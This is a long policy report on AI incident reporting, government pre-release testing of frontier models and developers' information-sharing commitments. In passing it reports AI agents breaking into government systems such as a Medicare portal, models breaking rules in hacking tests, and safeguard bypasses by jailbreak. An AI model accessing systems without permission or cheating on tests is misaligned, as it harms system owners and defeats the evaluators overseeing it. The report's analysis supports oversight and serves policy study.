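Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October and called the company's response "not good enough". According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said OpenAI had waited because it wanted more of the facts, and had since learned that it was better to tell people even with partial information. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's e-mail. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*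 reports the further explanation that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical people to contact.

Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time and notifies affected organizations before it fully understands an incident. The previous week, it had alerted the government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. That would meet New York's deadline, and it suggests that the August delay was more a choice than a technical necessity. However, a single quick notice, sent a few days before a public hearing, is limited evidence that OpenAI reports incidents promptly.

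The government also lost time. OpenAI had written to an address where members of the public report security flaws, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone at Services Australia read the message. The agency then focused on confirming and containing the breach. On 19 September a ministerial aide asked the agency's security chief whether he had involved the AI Safety Institute, and he had not. The aide suggested doing so soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

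The correspondence also shows that officials had their own reasons to keep the breach quiet for a while. The security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything unless both sides agreed. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in late September and complained about OpenAI's delay, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

### Near misses and early notice

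The Frontier Model Forum warned against broad reporting triggers and hasty deadlines in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face attack. Under its approach, sharing information about near misses would be mostly voluntary.

It rightly objects that hasty deadlines produce unreliable reports, but this hardly applies to the laws described here, because none of the three regimes requires a complete analysis at the outset. OpenAI published its technical report on Hugging Face on 26 August, 37 days after it had identified its agents as the probable attackers, and no authority could wait that long for a first warning. In its e-mail to Services Australia, itself a partial report, OpenAI described the flaw, listed what the agent had read and offered a briefing. That was enough for the agency to find the weakness and take the portal offline within six days.

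Early notice has drawbacks because first accounts change. When Albanese announced the breach, he mentioned three other Australian websites that the agents might have visited, and his deputy said those visits appeared to be normal. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it not public, on at least five government websites. An official who treats a first report as final may reassure people too soon. Rules with short deadlines should therefore require updates, as the European code does, and should not punish honest mistakes in the first report.

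The Forum is right that a duty to report every near miss would be unworkable. At the rates of rule-breaking UK AISI found in its hacking tests, a developer that ran 10,000 such tests would have to report roughly 800 to 1,400 events. Nearly all of them would be harmless, and officials would struggle to find the few that mattered.

The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents were completed break-ins for the organizations concerned, even if they were near misses compared with a catastrophe. Requiring developers to report completed break-ins would produce far fewer reports than requiring them to report every broken rule. By early October, according to Information Age, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of incidents involving its agents and was still reviewing about 50 petabytes of records. Even if the final number is several times higher, a small office could read that many short notices.

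A law could therefore require developers to report promptly whenever a model enters someone else's system without permission, regardless of the damage. Developers could report blocked attempts and odd behavior inside a test in periodic summaries. Large developers could add the number and kind of near misses to the summaries of internal risk they already send to California. The Forum's concern that mandatory reporting will make companies less candid with one another would still apply, but it would be weaker if officials received only totals and could ask about individual cases.

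Some support for a wider duty now comes from industry. Kwon said OpenAI would welcome mandatory disclosure because it would set "clear expectations", and that the company had been trying to invent a standard for its own voluntary notices. OpenAI had obvious reasons to sound cooperative in October, and it may prefer one predictable rule to a different demand from every government. His account is still useful because it suggests that staff who wanted to do the right thing had no rule on whom to contact and when.

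*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to put California's SB 53 into practice, argues that the state will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It lists how to sort incident reports among the early decisions that will shape the law for years.

Australia's government is considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents that involve AI. To prevent another delay like the one over Medicare, the rules would need to cover foreign developers and incidents that cause no serious damage, and require notice to the affected organization as well as an authority. The government would also need to publish an address for reports that someone checks at night and on weekends.

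## Sharing with more than one government

An American developer's model can harm people in any country, as Australia learned from the break-in at its Medicare portal, so other governments want to know what a new model can do before it is released. Developers also have reasons to let several governments test a model, but testing by each additional government takes time and adds risk. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked two companies to let American officials test first.

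### What another testing body adds and costs

Government testing bodies have different strengths. CAISI can consult American experts with classified knowledge of weapons, UK AISI builds realistic networks for hacking tests, and Singapore's institute has led much of the work on multilingual testing. Separate teams can also catch each other's mistakes. When the American and British institutes tested o1 in 2024, each ran its own tests, so a fault in one team's software could not distort both sets of results.

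A government can also act faster on results it receives directly. TRT Haber reports that the British prime minister saw the Zero Energy findings before UK AISI published them. A week earlier, an AI-assisted attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had cut millions of benefit claimants off from many of its online services. According to The Jakarta Post, attackers using AI had also recently targeted the Canadian government and the European Commission.

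Sharing with more governments takes more staff and computing power. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised US government evaluators a significant amount of computing power and engineers to work alongside them. If it made the same offer to five governments, it would need far more of both, partly to help different teams run much the same tests.

Each additional team also has accounts that someone could steal and a test environment that could fail, as UK AISI's did in July. But adding a team does not normally create another copy of the weights, and the developer may be the easier target. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) quotes Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, as saying that AI companies lack the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

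Conflicting instructions are harder to manage, because a developer cannot give a model to one government while obeying another that tells it to wait. For example, if the US government asked a company to hold back the Model Report it had committed to send the AI Office under the EU's Code of Practice, the company would have to refuse the request, delay its European release or break its commitment. If the instruction to wait is only a request, a legal duty elsewhere should take priority.

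### Joint tests by the international network

Public testing bodies have tried to reduce duplication by testing together. In November 2024, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members ran three joint exercises in its first year.

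| Exercise | Led by | Models | What the members tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom and Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Academic knowledge, invented claims about a supplied text, and ability in several languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore | Two open-weight models | Safeguards in ten languages |
| July 2025 | Singapore and United Kingdom | Open and closed models | Agents' handling of sensitive information, fraud and hacking tasks |

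In the 2024 pilot, members learned that small differences in method could change the results even when everyone tested the same model. Two laboratories may therefore report different scores only because they ran the test differently.

The February exercise showed that language makes comparison harder. Participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The languages ranged from English, French and Mandarin to Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks. Both people and an AI model graded the answers.

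The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI grader both varied with the language and the kind of harm. If a model appears less safe in Telugu than in English, it may be giving more dangerous answers, or the grader may be worse at reading Telugu. Evaluators can find out which by having fluent speakers grade a sample of the same answers. The network also recommended clearer instructions for human graders and translations that fit the local culture. For example, a literal translation of a request for help with a scam might mention a payment service that nobody in the country uses.

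Agents are even harder to compare because each laboratory also has to supply tools and a computing environment. In the July exercise, members therefore focused more on how to run such tests than on the scores.

These exercises are good evidence that governments can develop methods together, but weaker evidence that ten governments could share an unreleased model, because anyone could already download the models used in the first two exercises. The members also did not have to settle who would see a company's secrets first, the question in dispute in 2026.

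### The June restriction on foreign nationals

The US export controls of 12 June 2026 barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company disabled both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known case of the United States applying export controls to a particular frontier model.

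UK AISI helped attack Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic's account of the US order mentions no exception for allied evaluators. Read literally, the order would have stopped British officials from repeating those attacks just when the British and US governments had most reason to share findings.

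Anthropic says the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic checked the report and found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

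Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back. Anthropic cited UK AISI's work in its defense, but it had no joint British and American assessment of how serious such a bypass would be. If the two countries' institutes had agreed on one before the launch, officials would have had a better source than a competitor's report and Anthropic's reply.

American organizations regained access first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a selected group. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts that group at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day, but Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its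 foreign partners' access to Mythos 5.

By August, Anthropic and OpenAI needed US government approval for their lists of early-access partners, according to a CNBC report based on two unnamed sources and described in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House called participation voluntary.

### The September request

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. In June, the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office had asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026).

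A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared them with partners. Asked to justify this, the official replied, "Because they're American companies", and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

The US government reasonably wants to secure American systems, since a powerful hacking model may reveal weaknesses that take time to repair. But Britain also has hospitals and banks to protect, and giving British testers access does not release the model to the public. Washington can make such a request because the company is American, but the company's nationality is no reason to think an early British test would endanger anyone.

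How long the policy had existed is also unclear. UK AISI had tested Fable 5 before its release in June and GPT-6 Astra before its release earlier in September. Both tests could have complied with the policy if American evaluators had finished their own work first. Otherwise, either officials had made exceptions or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connects the request with the companies' launch of Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. The timing shows how a delay can have the same effect as a refusal. If the American review, which can last up to 30 days, ends just before launch and the company keeps its release date, British evaluators cannot test the model before release. They can still test the public version like any customer, but by then attackers can use it too.

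Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. Its announcement described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", and the company said it was working with the government to include more domestic and foreign partners as quickly as possible. Politico's September report said only that Anthropic appeared to be following the White House's request. In October, Butcher and LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* stated that the company had withheld the model because of the request. This is probably right, given the wording of the announcement, but Anthropic declined to comment.

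UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee earlier in September. He said the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, including GPT-6 Astra. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes him as saying that "trusted relationships" let the institute test a range of models representing "industry-wide capability jumps".

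De Zoete's argument works best for broad trends. If two companies' models are about equally good at hacking, testing one gives the government a fair idea of what attackers may soon be able to do. But that test shows much less about the other model's safeguards or behavior. For example, in UK AISI's study of cheating in hacking tests, GPT-5.4 broke the rules almost twice as often as Claude Mythos Preview.

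The British government also avoided a public quarrel. According to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, officials played down the likely effect and stressed that they were working closely with Washington. That same week, Prime Minister Andy Burnham had used UN meetings to propose a leading role for UK AISI and a single set of global AI standards, while Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

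### The October reversal

The restriction seems to have lasted only a few weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Butcher writes that the reversal restored UK AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although the September reports had named only Anthropic and OpenAI.

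The other accounts of the reversal rely on the Telegraph. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that Trump's representatives and the two companies had not immediately responded to questions. None of the accounts says whether the United States gave up its earlier turn or agreed to finish its reviews faster, which matters a great deal to a developer planning a launch.

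The testing of GPT-6.2 Astra is better evidence that cooperation continued. OpenAI released the model in mid-November and later said that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version. OpenAI did not say when the tests began, so UK AISI may have had that version for weeks before the launch or for only a few days. UK AISI's December results covered only OpenAI's models. The institute planned to test other companies' models on Zero Energy, but the results do not show whether Anthropic had supplied Mythos 5.1 by then.

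### Three ways to order access

Suppose a developer wants the American, British and Singaporean testing bodies to examine a model, and they need 30, 20 and 10 days respectively. Testing takes 60 days if they work one after another and 30 if they all start together. Under mutual recognition, the American body could test the model and the other two would accept its results, perhaps after five days of checks, which would take 35 days in all.

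| | Home government first | Simultaneous access | Mutual recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay in this example | 60 days, or less testing abroad if the launch date is fixed | 30 days | 35 days |
| Security | Fewer people have access at first, but allies learn of dangers later | More people have access at once, but every government can prepare its defenses | Fewest people use the model, but sensitive results travel between governments |
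| Independence | Home government can limit what others test | Each government reaches its own findings | Others may repeat the tester's mistakes |

Simultaneous access looks best for the most dangerous capabilities, as long as only a few trusted bodies take part. The teams should do their main analysis separately, so that one team's early conclusion does not influence the others, but they should tell each other about urgent flaws immediately. If the home government needs time to protect its own systems first, it could have a fixed head start, such as seven days. In the example, this would extend testing abroad to day 27, still within the American review.

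Mutual recognition would save the most work, and governments already use it for ordinary security products. Under the Common Criteria arrangement, many countries accept one another's certificates, but generally only for a fairly basic level of checking. AI testing bodies could start by accepting each other's routine tests and repeating the hacking and biology tests that matter most.

Even this would require sharing the full details of each test, not just a score, and the receiving government should rerun a small sample. A common scale for severity would also help. In June, Anthropic proposed rating jailbreaks by four things: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack, and how easy they are to find. Two governments that used this scale could at least see where they disagreed. Each would still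 have to decide for itself what to do, because a risk that one country can manage may be too great for another with weaker defenses.

A developer can use its agreement with each testing body to prepare for conflicting instructions from governments. It could promise to tell the body promptly if another government asks it to withhold a model, and to share the reason and expected end date where the law allows. If Anthropic and UK AISI had agreed on such a clause, the institute would at least have known whether to expect Mythos 5.1 late or not at all.

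## Staffing, independence and publication at the public testing bodies

Early access to a model helps a government only if its testing body can make use of it. The body needs engineers who can build a cyber range and tell a model's failure from a fault in their own software. Some of them need security clearance to compare what a model does with what intelligence agencies know about real attackers. The body also needs computing power, a director who stays long enough to hire people, and a reliable way to get an urgent finding to someone who can act on it.

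Computing power can be the smallest of a testing body's costs. Twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra on the Zero Energy range would cost about $5,000 at the median price. Staff cost much more. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year with overheads, $10 million would pay for 33 of them for a year and leave almost nothing for other expenses.

### Budgets and staff

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also reports a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings the 2026 total to about $15 million.

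An Associated Press report carried by ABC News puts the $10 million at about one-eighth of UK AISI's annual budget, which implies a budget of around $80 million. Transformer says UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. If that comparison includes the loan, it implies a little under $90 million, which is roughly consistent with the AP figure. Transformer's ratios also suggest that UK AISI has more money per employee, which it can spend on test environments or better pay. The gap in expertise may be smaller than the gap in budgets, because CAISI can call on specialists elsewhere in NIST and in other agencies.

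| | CAISI (later CAISSI) | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual funding | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | Roughly $80–90 million, as implied by press comparisons |
| Staff | Less than a third of the British number | More than three times the American number |
| Director in late 2026 | Acting director who also runs NIST | Henry de Zoete |
| Volume of testing | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | More than 30 systems in its first two years |
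| Recent public reports on named models | Chinese models, up to July 2026 | American and Chinese models, up to December 2026 |

The volume figures are not directly comparable, because one evaluation may take a day and another several weeks. Transformer instead compares the vulnerabilities credited to each institute in developers' system cards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This suggests that UK AISI, which is better funded, finds more, but developers decide what goes into a system card, and CAISI may have reported flaws that are too sensitive to mention. CAISI also found the two serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, so its staff can do such work.

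Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told a House hearing in July that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources". He said that testing experts can easily earn more at private companies and that he wanted to attract them to government for temporary "tours of duty". A bill that the House science committee had approved unanimously would give CAISI $20 million a year and a permanent basis in law. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will eventually need about $100 million. FedScoop reports that he proposed that amount but withdrew it because nobody could yet know what CAISI would need. Transformer's sources cite a House spending rule that capped the figure at $20 million.

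### Leadership and influence

The White House removed Collin Burns in April 2026, four days after he became CAISI's director. Burns had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. Tom's Hardware reports that he moved across the country and gave up Anthropic equity to take the job. It also cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration.

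Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a Commerce Department official said that Fall's appointment had always been temporary, but Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, cited reports that the White House had forced out both Burns and Fall. The department expected to announce a new director within weeks, but in November NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was still filling in. A developer negotiating access with CAISI in 2026 therefore dealt with four leaders, counting whoever ran the center before Burns.

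CAISI also had little say in the year's biggest decisions. It had little influence over the June export controls that took Anthropic's model offline, even though its parent department imposed them. According to Transformer, CAISI staff seem to have tested the model days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. But the outcome depended mainly on a struggle among senior officials, business leaders and the president's advisers.

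The officials above CAISI disagreed among themselves. Unnamed sources in Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) said that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Cairncross's head of policy was also about to leave, taking more technical expertise with him.

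In Britain, the route from testers to political leaders depends more on who holds particular jobs. A former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became UK AISI's interim director in September 2025, and the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. If the institute finds something alarming, someone who worked on the test can therefore explain it to the prime minister directly. A new prime minister could end this arrangement.

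### What CAISI published, and what stopped

CAISI's public evaluations concentrated on Chinese models. NIST lists an evaluation of several leading DeepSeek models, published in September 2025. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) credits CAISI with finding significant security vulnerabilities and helping businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. In November 2025, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it was the most capable Chinese model at its release but was behind the leading American models. CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026.

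In June, Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government implemented the executive order of 2 June, according to unnamed people cited in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. These people also said the White House had told CAISI to take down its May announcement about testing models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI continued to evaluate models internally.

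The halt was partial. On 17 July, CAISI published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI found that the model's general abilities matched those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and that its hacking abilities matched those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Six days later, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of another Moonshot model, Kimi K3 (CAISI, 2026).

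Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, which ran without their safeguards. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, it never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading American models did so in about half the cases. But Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

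This warning was useful because Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July, which gave defenders about four days to prepare before anyone could download the model. The two institutes also explained that the simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route for the attacker, so readers could judge the danger for themselves. Nothing in these results would help someone carry out an attack.

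ABC News reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Based on the public record, the pause seems to have had exceptions for Chinese models, at least in July. The Wall Street Journal's sources had said the pause was temporary while the order took effect, but by November five months had passed. For information about American models, the public depended on UK AISI and on what the developers chose to reveal.

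CAISI may also have stopped reporting whether Chinese models censor answers or repeat Communist Party talking points. The administration's own AI Action Plan directed it to study this and to publish the results where appropriate. Khanna cited reports that the latest evaluations left out such findings, and asked Commerce whether CAISI would continue testing for them. Officials still have the information if CAISI only stopped publishing it, but if the testing itself stopped, there may be nobody in government who has it.

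UK AISI has continued to publish on both American and Chinese models. Besides its work on GPT-6 Astra and on cheating in hacking tests, it has released cyber results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it selected as candidates for the most capable open-weight hacking model at the time of release. It also publishes research that shows its own mistakes, including its account of the July incident. AISI still chooses what to withhold, as it did with its biological results on o1. It also cannot publish pre-release tests of any model it did not receive after the US government's September request to developers.

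### Questions from Congress

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, was the first to complain, asking Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He supported the NSA's new role in testing but saw no reason for it to replace CAISI's public work. He mainly argued that open findings help American researchers and companies, which is harder for this administration to dismiss than a complaint about its motives.

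On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its policy on restricting access to advanced models. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that they wanted an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary. Ten days later, Khanna asked the Commerce Department to explain the changes of director, the deleted announcement and the blocked reports by 1 September.

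The Commerce Department has a poor record of answering such letters. In October, House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026) quoted Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, as saying that the department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. Her complaint covers the whole department and comes from the opposition party, but it suggests that a letter from a minority member is a weak check on a testing body. A committee's majority can usually issue a subpoena, and Congress can attach conditions to funding.

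### Closeness to the White House

By 12 October the center was using its new name, CAISSI. That day, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* described a report by The Information that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. An unnamed White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center six months earlier. That would date their involvement to about April, when the White House removed Burns.

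The Associated Press reported in November that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The article did not name the office and relied on two former government officials, who withheld their names to protect current staff. The two reports may describe the same change. Neither makes clear whether the White House can alter test results or only wants to see them sooner.

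The case for the move is reasonable. CAISI had technical knowledge in June but little influence, and a director with direct access to the president's advisers might have given it more. Some people told the Associated Press that the center could also gain prominence and money. Secrecy is also well justified when a report describes an unrepaired flaw, or when publishing it would reveal what American intelligence knows about a foreign hacking group.

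The danger is that officials who have promised rapid AI growth will decide whether the public hears that a leading American model is unsafe. They could delay a report until after the model's launch, remove its most worrying comparison, or decline to order more tests. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter requiring secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

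There is no public evidence that the White House has changed a finding. But such evidence is unlikely to emerge, since readers would need the original report to notice that someone had softened it. Secrecy and political control are therefore riskier together than separately. Closeness to political leaders need not by itself silence evaluators, since UK AISI publishes alarming results while one of its leaders advises the prime minister. But Britain has less to lose commercially when the results embarrass American companies, so its example would be more convincing if the institute had published equally harsh findings about a British developer.

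Keeping CAISI entirely under the Commerce Department would not make it neutral either, because the department created it in 2025 to enhance American innovation as well as evaluate it. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving the center to another department because promoting growth could conflict with safety. The Energy Department has security expertise and supercomputers, but it also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

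Two rules would probably protect evaluators better than moving the center elsewhere in government. The first would give the director a fixed term and allow removal only for misconduct or neglect. The second would require CAISSI to publish an unclassified summary of each evaluation within a set time after release, with a classified annex where needed, as the senators requested for their own letter. If the White House wanted to withhold a summary, it could give its reasons to the congressional committees. A permanent legal basis and a larger budget would make the center harder to abolish, but neither would by itself stop an official from holding back a report.

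### Dependence on the companies

Evaluators also have reasons to be lenient with developers. Under voluntary agreements, a company that dislikes a report can give evaluators less time with its next model, or a more restricted version of it. This pressure is strongest on a foreign body such as UK AISI, whose government is neither the company's home regulator nor its largest customer. Developers may also supply staff and computing power, as Anthropic promised American evaluators in 2026. A testing body that relies on this help will find it harder to refuse the company's conditions.

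The public record so far gives some reassurance that a testing body can publish criticism without losing access. UK AISI published unflattering findings about GPT-6 Astra in September and still received GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. The known threat to UK AISI's access that autumn came from the White House rather than the developer. However, outsiders cannot tell how many criticisms evaluators left out of their reports to preserve a relationship, so one developer's continued cooperation shows only that it will tolerate some bad publicity.

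Recruitment creates a similar conflict, because the people who best understand frontier models have often worked for the companies that make them. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led research at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. Evaluators may hold shares in a former employer, stay friends with its staff, or hope to return at a much higher salary. Kratsios's tours of duty would bring in scarce skills, but someone who plans to leave government in two years has a reason not to offend future employers.

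Burns gave up his equity to deal with the most obvious financial conflict, but still lost the job. If past work for a developer is enough to disqualify a director, the government will have few experts to choose from. It could instead require evaluators to sell their shares, keep them off tests of a recent employer's models, and make them wait before joining a company whose model they tested. These rules are hard for a small team to follow and would be easier with a larger staff. If only three people can run a difficult hacking test and two used to work at OpenAI, excluding those two from tests of OpenAI's models leaves one person to do the work and nobody to check it.

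Companies' support for a testing body deserves some caution for the same reason. In June, OpenAI called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, and talked with administration officials about preserving CAISI's power. OpenAI may value competent testing, and better funding would help even if its motives were mixed. But it also had a working relationship with CAISI, and the new process gave more power to security officials who might delay its products. Developers are now also promoting outside evaluators that they choose themselves, which led Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn to ask the Associated Press what role would remain for government testing. A public body has the clearest role where a company has no reason to pay for the test, such as checking a competitor's open model or telling officials that a planned release should wait.

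## Checking whether developers share what they promised

A public testing body knows whether a developer gave it a model before release and what information came with it. Journalists, legislators and customers have to work this out from published promises, system cards and whatever the testing body chooses to publish. This is fairly easy when a developer has promised something public, such as a document on release day. It is much harder when the developer has promised to share information in confidence, because outsiders can't tell whether it shared everything or nothing.

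### The promises

Seven leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024 (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). One of the eight commitments was to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Because the commitment is only to "work toward" sharing, a company could keep it without sharing anything. The companies also promised to join a forum for sharing and to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do.

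At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which covered risk management, accountability and openness to outsiders. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework, and anyone can check whether they have. Stelling and colleagues counted twelve companies that had done so and six that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Each framework contains the company's own promises about whom it will tell and when.

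The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promised four things:

- to monitor its models' capabilities and behavior during training and use
- to have an internal team check that this monitoring works
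- to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator"
- to name an independent committee of its board to receive the reports

None of the four requires a company to show the auditor's findings to the government or the public. Under the accord, a company could therefore learn a great deal about its own models without telling outsiders anything.

In November, the Associated Press reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. According to CNA, the companies agreed on 3 December to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim to have" the board committee review compliance by the January date, so a late review would not necessarily break the agreement.

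### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 companies. A company earned a point only if it had itself published enough evidence by the end of 2024, so press reports and leaks did not count. Two researchers separately made each of the 480 judgments and agreed on 75.6 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent.

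Four of the indicators concerned information sharing:

| Indicator | Companies that earned the point |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum for sharing | 16 of 16 (100%) |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 of 16 (56.3%) |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information about risks | 7 of 16 (43.8%) |
| Shares information with governments | 2 of 16 (12.5%) |

The average for information sharing was also 53 percent, but every company earned the first point just by belonging to a consortium run by US AISI. Without that point, the average falls to 37.5 percent.

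Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing with governments, because they had signed memoranda with US AISI in August 2024. Companies had to share more than they tell the public, so the researchers rejected Meta's claim that it had met the commitment by publishing material about its models.

The commitments were so vague that the researchers had to decide for themselves what counted as meeting each one, which explains many of their initial disagreements. They also gave a company credit for a constructive step even if it did something else that worked against that step. The paper gives the average score for protecting model weights as 17 percent in the summary and 22.9 percent in the results. This error doesn't affect the figures on sharing.

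The government figure is also out of date. Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026, and both would probably now earn the point under the same rule. That would raise the figure to four of the 16 companies.

### Scoring the safety frameworks

Stelling and colleagues graded each framework's promises on a scale from 0 to 100 percent and gave less credit for "may" and "aim to" than for "will". Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 each scored 90 percent on sharing with governments and other companies because they specified what they would share and with whom. For example, Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed protections beyond ASL-2, a set of safeguards defined in its framework. Seven of the twelve companies scored 25 percent or less.

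Google DeepMind scored 50 percent. It listed what it would share but said it would "aim" to inform "appropriate government authorities" only if a model reached a critical capability level and posed a material risk to public safety. The company therefore decides whether the risk is material, which authority is appropriate and how hard to try, so it could keep this promise without ever contacting a government.

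The two studies give very different pictures of OpenAI.

| Company | Public evidence of sharing by the end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Promise to share in its framework (Stelling and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 100% | 90% |
| OpenAI | 100% | 10% |
| Amazon | 75% | 75% |
| Google | 75% | 50% |

Both of OpenAI's scores can be right. It had a testing agreement with the US government, but its framework did not specify what it would share, so it could share less the following year without breaking a promise. Its later work with UK AISI shows that a company with a weak written promise may still share a lot.

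A developer may also fail to keep a strong written promise. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card (another name for a system card), although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. They also disclose that their organization, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework, which is a reason to be cautious about G42's score, one of the two highest. Anthropic has since rewritten the framework they scored.

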